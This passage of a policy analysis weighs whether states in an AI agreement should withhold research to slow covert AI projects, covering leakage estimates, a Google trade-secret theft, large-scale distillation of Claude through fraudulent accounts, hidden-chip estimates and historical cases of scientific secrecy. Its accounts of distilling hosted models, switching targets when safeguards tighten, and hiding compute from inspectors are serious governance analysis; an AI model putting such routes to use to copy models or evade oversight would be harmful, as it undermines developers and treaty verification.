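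Competition with China explains much of this support. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren thinks the report is vague about the security risks but agrees with its recommendation that the United States build up its own open models.

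China's government supports openness in its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for cross-border open-source communities and for help to poorer countries in building AI capacity. Commey treats the releases of DeepSeek and Moonshot as industrial examples of this policy. The congressional report instead describes a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Both accounts could be true, since a free model can help its users and still give its country of origin influence over them.

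Each government therefore has a reason to keep releasing models as long as the other does. A joint promise to stop would reduce that pressure, because neither would lose the market to its rival by stopping. It would not satisfy the startups, or a country like Brazil that wants a model it can run and change for itself.

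## Whether secrets would hold, and whether secrecy invites theft

Withholding a method hinders a covert project only while the method stays secret. Supporters of joint withholding think enough methods would stay secret to justify the effort. The AI Futures Project expects many methods to leak even from guarded sites, which is one reason it would publish them. Opponents of secrecy can also argue that it would backfire, because rivals would steal what they can now read openly.

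A covert project has at least six ways to get work that the parties don't publish:

| Route | What it carries | Would a promise not to publish close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who change jobs or talk | Methods | Only for public talks and papers |
| Spying on people and their messages | Mostly methods | No |
| Theft of files | Methods and weights | No |
| Distillation through a hosted model | Part of a model's capability | No |
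| Independent rediscovery | Methods | No, but it may slow it |
| Publication by states outside the agreement | Methods and weights | No |

For a covert project, all of these routes are worse than downloading a published paper, which takes seconds and carries no risk. A spy may get caught, a stolen file may be out of date, and rediscovering a method may take months.

### People who know the methods

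An engineer who promised not to publish a technique could not give a public talk about it, but she could still explain it to new colleagues if she changed jobs. Withholding publication might even make her more attractive to a covert project, because its staff could no longer learn the technique from papers.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few leading researchers moving to a country outside the agreement would help that country's program disproportionately. It wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does for employees of some research offices. Travel advice would not affect a covert project that recruited from companies in its own country.

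Intelligence agencies can also recruit people who stay in their jobs, or pressure them through their families and finances. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might run a national program to build superintelligence, calls insider threats a big problem. It also judges security at leading laboratories far too weak to stop an attack that a hostile state prioritizes.

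### How much the AI Futures Project expects to leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. Its guess is 47 percent under filtered transparency, where researchers work at a guarded site but go home, and 14 percent under algorithmic security, where they stay inside.

The group's reasoning depends on how much progress comes from easily shared ideas, such as new architectures, and how much from large datasets. Companies would keep much of their training data secret even if all research were open, so a policy of publishing nearly all methods could still leave a covert project without a third of the progress.

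By these figures, publishing everything would leak 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency. Filtered transparency would leak 33 points more than algorithmic security, mainly because it lets researchers go home. Keeping researchers from going home may therefore reduce leaking more than restricting what they publish.

A company that stopped publishing but changed nothing else would have none of the controls of a guarded site, so its leakage would probably be between 47 and 67 percent. If so, a promise not to publish would, by itself, keep less than a fifth of algorithmic progress from a covert project that would otherwise have got it.

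The group stresses that its members are not security experts and that these are very rough guesses. It would welcome forecasts from security experts, especially of how long each leak would take. The percentages don't reflect whether a covert project learns a method within a week or after three years. That is a serious omission for an agreement whose inspectors are racing to find the project.

### The theft at Google

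American courts have examined one theft of AI know-how in detail. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. During that time, a Chinese technology startup offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to develop systems for training large models.

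In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

The theft convictions stood. Each count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under one year in total. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

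The files that prosecutors described contained methods, not weights. Some concerned the close fit between software and chips, which the AI Futures Project considers hard to pass on. Stolen documents can contain details that nobody could remember, but the thief may not be able to use them. Ding's company claimed in one document that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, but it was promoting itself, and building a data centre takes much more than having the plans.

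Prosecutors had the stolen files, the company's documents and Ding's application to a Chinese government-backed talent program, but they still couldn't prove on the espionage counts that he meant to help the government. Parties to an agreement would have similar trouble showing that a theft served a covert state project, but they could demand inspections on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

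### Security levels for weights

In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, at level 2 professional attackers looking for easy targets, and at level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer at level 4 can withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and at level 5 can withstand those agencies even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 quickly.

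A covert project with its government's full support would presumably count as a top priority, so only level 5 would be enough. Companies' public promises fall well short of that. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it expected them to stop most criminal groups, but it excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. Its security may well have improved since.

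The AI Futures Project also applies level 5 to methods. Of its proposals for continuing research, it rates only algorithmic security as possibly good enough ("maybe").

People with permission to use a model's weights can also leak them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Parties that shared weights with a long list of allies would run the same risk.

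### Distillation in 2026

Anyone with access to a hosted model can try to distill it by training another model on its outputs, without a break-in or a publication. The new model may acquire some of the original's skills, but not its weights or training method. A promise not to publish does not prevent distillation as long as the parties let customers use their best models.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

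By October, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Its figure for Moonshot had risen from 3.4 million to more than 23 million. Its figure for DeepSeek had risen from 150,000 to more than 12 million, all within two weeks in July.

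In April, a White House memo similarly accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The same week, a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

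NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The three American security agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

When American officials raised distillation in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A commentary from Fudan University attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

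Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and its counts depend on its own attribution of the traffic. It says it used technical records to match the traffic to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the companies gained. The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers still need advanced computing power. A covert project would need its own chips and a reasonably good model to train.

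Access to a hosted model can also help a covert project with its methods. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build internal training infrastructure and advance its research on model architectures. A company doesn't need to extract any secrets to use a model for some of its engineering. The parties could therefore withhold every paper and still help a covert project by giving it access to a hosted model.

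Hosted models are also easier to guard than methods, because the developer can watch who uses them. Anthropic claims that new defences have cut distillation of Claude by 90 to 99 percent, though they also block a small number of legitimate requests. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company expects to have to keep adapting its defences indefinitely as others look for ways round them, and has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to do so. A state-backed covert project might well make such an attempt.

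### Rediscovery and publication elsewhere

A covert team can also develop a method itself. About half of the innovations in the estimate Scher cites took less than roughly 10^21 operations to develop, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval for a training run. The agreement would still ban the research, but inspectors who looked only for large training runs would miss it.

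Rivals can also learn what to look for from a new product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most details of its training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on its training. This looked like fast independent rediscovery, but the three American agencies now say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. Both accounts could be partly true, so it is hard to know how long a team without access to American models would have taken.

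DeepSeek's paper gave everyone else a working method, regardless of how DeepSeek developed it. A company outside the agreement could legally publish such a paper too. The MIRI draft's rule against assisting banned research could not bind a South Korean researcher in Seoul if South Korea had not signed.

The parties have more influence over weights than over methods from countries outside the agreement, because they could deny those countries the chips needed to train a frontier model. The MIRI team also proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed there. But researchers in those countries could still discover a useful method on a small cluster and publish it online.

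After a leak, the MIRI draft would let the treaty's technical body immediately lower the limits on computing and redraw the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The changes would last 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. They could limit what a covert project did on declared chips, but not on hidden ones.

### Would restraint cause more spying?

Withholding a method that would otherwise be published gives others a reason to steal it, and they gain more the further it is ahead of the best method they already have. Commey's model supports part of this argument, because groups in it search harder for an AI model they value more, but he did not test how they respond to tighter secrecy.

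Even if secrecy led to more theft, a covert project might still be worse off than if the method were published. Suppose that withholding a method leads to ten theft attempts that would not otherwise have occurred, and that each has an independent one-in-five chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the project would get the method about 89 percent of the time, after some delay and expense. If the parties had published the method, the project would have been certain to get it, immediately and for free. *AI 2040* concedes this about its own policy, calling a published breakthrough "a huge gift" to covert projects.

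The greater danger is that a spy who enters a laboratory to learn about a training technique could also copy the weights of its newest model. The spy might not have come if the company had published the technique. Each government might also see the other's spying as preparation to break the agreement, and start its own covert project.

How much withholding would increase spying depends on what the parties publish now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their best weights and many of their methods secret, so foreign agencies have had reason to spy on them for years. Spying would increase more at Chinese companies that now release their weights, because American agencies might start trying to steal the kind of models that American engineers can download today.

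Ding's theft is a poor example of spying caused by restraint. The judge's ruling on espionage covered May 2022 to April 2023, about two years before the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back more papers. Ding also took details of chips and data centres that Google had kept secret all along. The centrifuge designs that a spy took in the 1970s from Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, had also been secret all along.

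The distillation cases give the claim somewhat more support, because no one would need thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model whose weights were freely available. But Anthropic kept Claude's weights closed throughout 2026, so secrecy alone can't explain why the reported exchanges rose so sharply that year. Better models, more detection and a shortage of chips in China are plausible reasons.

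Thieves seem to switch targets when one becomes harder to reach. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil its Fable model, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes unverified reports from anonymous sources that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. If those reports are right, the parties would have to tighten access to all their leading models at about the same time, or a covert project could use the least protected one.

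In both accounts, the companies switched from one hosted model to another. Neither account is evidence that they turned to burglary or bribery when distillation became harder.

### How to tell the causes apart

If spying rose after an agreement took effect, opponents of secrecy would blame publication restraint, while others could argue that spying rose because AI had become more valuable. Investigators could test these explanations by comparing spying on methods that companies withheld because of the agreement with spying on material that had always been secret.

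Suppose investigators counted 20 attempts to steal training methods in the year before the agreement and 40 in the year after. If attempts to steal chip designs also doubled over the same period, from 30 to 60, something other than restraint probably caused both increases. If attempts on chip designs stayed at 30, restraint would be a much more likely cause of the rise in attempts on training methods. Investigators would still have to check that spies had not merely switched targets.

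A cap on compute makes the comparison harder. Once a country can't add chips, better methods become its main way to get ahead, so their value rises whether or not anyone publishes them. This may already be happening in China, where developers short of computing power find distillation attractive, according to The Straits Times. The parties could separate the effect of the cap from that of the publication rule by introducing the cap first and the rule a year later. If theft began to rise with the cap, that would count against the claim that withholding methods caused the rise. A second jump after the publication rule would support that claim.

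Investigators would also have to count attempts the same way throughout. Anthropic named three laboratories in February and seven in October, but better detection may explain part of that increase. An agreement that paid informants and sent inspectors into laboratories would uncover more theft even if the amount of theft stayed the same.

Evidence of what the thieves were looking for would be more useful than the total number of thefts. If a captured agent had instructions to find a technique that companies had recently stopped publishing, the decision to withhold it would be the obvious explanation for the attempt. It would not be the obvious explanation if the instructions asked for weights and chip designs, since spies might have sought those before the agreement too. Intelligence agencies hold most of this evidence and rarely release it, because it can reveal how they catch spies.

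## How much time withholding would cost a covert project

A covert project's strength depends on how many chips it has and how efficient its methods are. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new training technique halves the operations needed to reach some level of capability, a project with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 2,000, so its effective compute has doubled.

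Inspectors try to reduce the number of hidden chips, while restraint in publishing is meant to keep the covert project's methods inefficient. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so losing two-thirds of its chips would set the project back as much as using methods that are a third as efficient.

### How many chips a project could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the start of a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting compute a year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

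One branch of *AI 2040* follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them go to AI research and development, so the declared researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

The group's median estimate of what China could divert is higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to a reader who quoted it. That figure doesn't allow for inspectors finding the chips later. Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent. Most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

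Past smuggling suggests that hiding half a million chips is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Evading a treaty would be harder than evading export controls, because smuggled chips can now run in ordinary data centres that no foreign inspector visits. Smuggling on this scale also leaves traces. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, though inspectors who know that chips are missing may still not know where they are.

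A reader of *AI 2040* was baffled that its covert project seems to need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, when the deal begins only about a year before companies would otherwise have built it. The AI Futures Project replied that the covert team is short of chips. If progress depended only on chips, a team with 1/200 as many would need 200 years to do one year's work. Progress also depends on people and ideas, so the real delay would be much shorter. Astral Codex Ten gives the group's estimate as "somewhere north of a decade".

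### A worked example

Suppose an agreement lasts four years and methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate the MIRI draft relies on. Anyone with access to every new method would gain an 81-fold improvement in efficiency (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A covert project would get only the part of that improvement that comes from leaked methods.

Improvements in efficiency multiply, so it makes sense to measure leakage on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a project that gets half of the progress gains as much as if it had received everything from two of the four years, which is 9-fold. If a share L leaks, the gain is

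3^(4 × L)

The AI Futures Project's rough guesses for L, described in the previous section, give these results for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and no discoveries of its own:

| Policy | Share leaked | Gain after four years | Effective compute, in H100-equivalents at starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 19-fold | 9.5 million |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 7.9-fold | 3.9 million |
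| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9-fold | 0.9 million |

A covert project would have about ten times as much effective compute under total research transparency as under algorithmic security. If the whole field improved threefold a year, it would take about 2.1 years to make a tenfold gain.

Under filtered transparency, a covert project's effective compute would be 2.4 times lower than under total transparency, a difference of about ten months of progress. A bare promise not to publish would presumably set the project back less.

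The benefit also builds slowly. The difference between total transparency and algorithmic security would be only 1.8-fold after one year and 3.2-fold after two. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and if an AI agreement collapsed as quickly, withholding would not have achieved much.

The number of hidden chips matters at least as much as leakage. The AI Futures Project's highest estimate of diverted compute is 14 times its lowest, while its most open and most secretive policies differ by a factor of ten. If better inspections could cut the hidden share from 1.4 percent to 0.1 percent, they would slow a covert project more than four years of algorithmic security would.

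The result also depends on what the leak percentages mean. If 14 percent leakage means 14 percent of the final 81-fold gain, instead of 14 percent of the steps towards it, the difference between the two policies falls from tenfold to about 4.5-fold.

### The project's own discoveries

The 2.1 years is how long the whole field would need to make up the difference. A covert project that relied on leaks alone would need much longer. Under algorithmic security, it would need about 19 years to reach the 19-fold gain it would get in four years under total transparency.

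A competent covert project would do its own research rather than wait for leaks. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that improved its methods 10-fold to 100-fold ("an OOM or two") over about ten years of a ban on AI research. The participant offered this as a story, but it gives a rough idea of what a hidden team might do unaided.

At the lower end, the project's own work would make its methods about 1.26 times as efficient each year. If leaks add to this, the project would reach a 19-fold gain in about 3.0 years under total research transparency and 7.7 years under algorithmic security, so secrecy would delay it by about 4.6 years. At the upper end, the delay would be about 2.3 years.

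Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because a team would sometimes work out a method just before someone else published it. The team would waste more effort this way when more methods leaked, which would narrow the gap between the two policies.

### If governments slow discovery too

Withholding is less useful when methods improve slowly, because there is less to withhold. If governments held back new methods, as under Plan A, and progress slowed to 1.3-fold a year, methods would become only 2.9 times as efficient over four years. The methods available to a covert project relying on leaks would become 2.0 times as efficient under total transparency and 1.2 times as efficient under algorithmic security, a difference of only about 1.7-fold.

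Another measure of the effect is the time the project needs to reach a fixed goal. Suppose it needs a 19-fold gain to build something dangerous and improves its methods tenfold per decade through its own work. Suppose also that inspectors have a steady chance of finding it and take two years on average. The two-year figure is invented, as it was in the earlier comparison of inspection with open release.

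| Policy | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 3.0 years; 22% chance of staying hidden that long | 7.3 years; 2.7% |
| Algorithmic security | 7.7 years; 2.2% | 11.0 years; 0.4% |

Slowing discovery adds about 4.2 years to the project's wait, and algorithmic security adds about 4.6. If the governments do both, the wait grows by about 8 years, nearly the sum of the two separate delays. The policies partly substitute for each other in reducing risk, however. Either one alone cuts the project's chance of reaching its goal undetected from 22 percent to less than 3 percent, and adding the other removes only about two more percentage points.

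This supports the AI Futures Project's decision to publish methods, provided that governments can slow discovery. If they try and fail, publishing everything would leave the parties in the situation shown in the top left corner of the table, where secrecy would have given them some protection.

Withholding would also matter more under a longer agreement. Even at 1.3-fold a year, the difference in leaked methods would reach tenfold after about 17 years. Some participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* would restrict the supply of chips and let methods keep improving slowly, and one thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Over such a period, whether researchers published their methods could matter as much as in the four-year example.

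### Small experiments and large training runs

Research on how developers find new methods complicates these calculations. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that about half of innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which is the figure Scher cites.

A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 60,000 experiments of that size at once. It would run out of good researchers long before it ran out of chips. For this half of the innovations, withholding would delay the project only by the time its researchers took to come up with each idea and test it themselves.

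Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most important innovations help small and large training runs by different amounts. Suppose a technique cuts the compute needed for a very large run by a factor of seven but only halves it for a small run. Publishing that technique would help a team limited to small runs much less than the worked example assumes.

Barnett's finding suggests that a hidden team could make many discoveries with very little equipment, but the finding by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the team might get little benefit from some important methods until it could use them on a large scale.

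How much this limits a covert project depends on the project's size. An H100's top speed is roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in three months, far above the 10^26 at which China's draft export rules would class a model as frontier. A state project of this size could use most methods that work only at scale. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, could perform only about 5 × 10^22 operations in the same time.

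A publication can also be more valuable when an idea's success depends on scale. A hidden team lacks the compute to test every promising idea at full size. If a leading company reports which of its ideas still worked in a very large run, the team can skip the ones that didn't. A paper describing a hundred techniques that failed at scale might save the team more compute than a paper describing one new technique. An agreement that withheld only successful methods would leave these reports of failures available.

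### What the project already has

The covert project would begin with every paper, code repository and downloadable model that was public when the agreement started. In the worked example, this starting point is the same under every policy, so the choice of policy affects only the 81-fold gain that comes afterwards.

Companies also have methods they have never published. Their value is hard to measure, but the gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea. Estimates of that gap from Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute range from four to seven months. If the whole gap came from unpublished methods, and new methods tripled training efficiency each year, the unpublished methods would make training 1.4 to 1.9 times as efficient. The true figure may be lower, because closed models also benefit from larger training runs and private data.

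Releasing everything the companies know when they sign would therefore help a covert project about as much as publishing one year of new results that would otherwise stay under algorithmic security. In an agreement meant to last a decade, a rule on new results would matter much more than how well companies guarded what they already knew, though that would become more important if the agreement lasted only a year.

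A clause that covered only new discoveries would also be hard to apply. If a company published a technique in the second year and said it had used the technique since before the agreement, inspectors would have to search its old code to check.

### What released weights would save

How much time a covert project would save by downloading a model instead of training one depends on how many chips it has. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold in China's draft rules. The table compares that model with a hypothetical one that took 10^27, again assuming that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed:

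| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to train a 2 × 10^25 model | Time to train a 10^27 model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99 years | about 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 58 days | 7.9 years |
| 500,000 | 28 hours | 58 days |

These are minimum times because they leave out failed runs, data preparation and the difficulty of spreading one run over chips at several secret sites. They still show that withholding weights would hinder small groups far more than a large state project. A rogue group with 16 chips could never train either model, but it might be able to run one it had downloaded.

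Released weights would save the covert project in *AI 2040* only a modest amount of chip time, because it could train the hypothetical larger model in about two months if it already knew how. They would also save it the work of assembling training data and practice tasks, and of learning by trial and error how to keep such a large run stable. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore gets some of the benefit of the secret methods and data, even without learning what they are.

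The project could also use a released model while it was still setting up its own training. If the agreement limited how capable frontier models could be and developers released models at that limit, the project would start there and could use all its chips to go further.

### If AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that a covert project improves its methods slowly by itself. It might improve them faster if AI systems could do the research. A hidden cluster could run more than 60,000 small experiments at once, and its research would no longer be limited by how fast people could design them.

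If AI researchers let the project triple the efficiency of its own methods each year, matching the whole field's rate in the worked example, it would reach the 19-fold gain in about 1.6 years under total research transparency and 2.4 years under algorithmic security. Secrecy would then delay it by about nine months instead of 4.6 years.

A reader of *AI 2040* thought even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a covert project. The reader assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could in principle run at least 1.5 million simulated people. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan would keep new chips from covert projects, but that leaves open whether the chips a project already has would be enough. The reader's estimate requires software that does as much with each operation as the brain does, and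 nobody knows how to write it. A project that found such software would have little need for other people's research papers.

Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research. If most useful discoveries need large experiments, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and withholding the results of other laboratories' experiments would still delay them. If small experiments are usually enough, withholding would lose most of its effect soon after the project obtained a capable model.

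Automation at the declared sites would have the opposite effect. If companies there used AI researchers to improve methods tenfold a year, and the governments let them, the difference between total transparency and algorithmic security would grow to about 130-fold in four years. Publishing methods would then be much more help to a hidden team that lacked such researchers. The value of withholding methods therefore depends heavily on whether the hidden team has the weights of a model that can do research.

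The starting date matters for the same reason. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI systems can fully automate coding, and the group would prefer to begin earlier. It worries much more about covert projects if the agreement begins after systems can do this, when a government might already have copied the weights of such a system to a hidden data centre.

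## What happened when scientists and governments agreed not to publish

No states have yet withheld AI methods under an agreement, so estimates of how much would leak rest on judgement. But scientists and governments have tried to keep other dangerous research unpublished. Nuclear physicists tried in 1939 and 1940. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands tried from 1960 with research on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. In 2011 American officials tried to withhold parts of two papers on bird flu.

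### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee there, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might power a bomb. He had worried about chain reactions for years, and in 1935 he had urged British physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed secrecy to him in 1939.

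On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Joliot's group and Columbia's were the only two then running experiments to see whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembers telling Joliot that nobody should publish if the neutrons appeared. Weart describes a vaguer letter, in which Szilard suggested that physicists might need to take steps and that a cable might follow. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that uranium does release neutrons.

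The plan still nearly worked. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a full proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

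Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, but his team also had practical objections. They doubted everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They had also seen a mistaken news report that the Washington group had already found the same neutrons.

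On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he approached authors one at a time. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element now called plutonium.

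The government left the physicists to organise this themselves. In June two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited group. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

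Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement is the clearest sign that withholding results achieved something. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

However, the German project had other problems. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes the German physicists as divided. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Secrecy also kept useful information from friendly countries, since British scientists thought carbon was an unlikely choice too.

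A single published paper could undo some of this work. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, though he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that 10 kilograms would be enough, and Holloway says they stressed how much the paper had helped them.

### What Georgy Flerov noticed

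In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. They reported it in the *Physical Review*, but no American published a response. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, one Soviet account says this was one of the things that convinced Soviet physicists that the Americans had a secret project.

Flerov later found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says that atomic research disappeared from the journals at the end of 1940.

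Soviet spies had told Moscow about Britain's bomb project before Flerov made the appeal that some Russian accounts treat as decisive. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A secret British report on how to build one reached Moscow the next month. Nobody acted on the report, because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap and German troops were advancing on the city. On 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about a German project, Stalin ordered work to resume.

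According to a review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, Flerov's letter probably would not have been enough by itself. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit the intelligence reports. Even so, Flerov had used a library to work out what the Soviet Union otherwise needed spies to learn.

A complete halt in publication is much stronger evidence of a secret than a partial one. Suppose journals normally carry two papers a month on a subject, arriving at random. Over three months a reader would expect six, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−6), or about one in 400. If authors withheld half their papers, the reader would see about three, but three or fewer would appear about 15 percent of the time even if nothing were withheld.

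An AI agreement between states would presumably be public, so outsiders would know that the parties were withholding something without having to infer it as Flerov did. They might still be able to infer which research mattered. If companies published freely on most subjects but suddenly stopped writing about one way of training models, a covert project would have a good reason to try it. A detailed list of restricted research would be an even better guide. The parties could broaden the list or withhold some unimportant work as cover, but then legitimate researchers would lose access to more research.

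Publication restraint would also deprive inspectors of the clue that Flerov used. A well-known researcher who stops publishing while her colleagues carry on may have joined a covert project, but her silence means very little if the whole field goes quiet. The parties could avoid some of this loss by requiring researchers to send withheld papers to the inspectors, much as American physicists sent theirs to Breit. A researcher who sent nothing would then stand out, though the inspectors' files would become an obvious target for spies.

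### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which can fuel a bomb, from the heavier ones. During the Second World War the United States mostly used another method, gaseous diffusion. Its plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the MIT researcher R. Scott Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

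The modern centrifuge came out of a Soviet program that used captured scientists. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, left in 1956, and American intelligence agents persuaded him to repeat his work in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the later American and European machines to that work.

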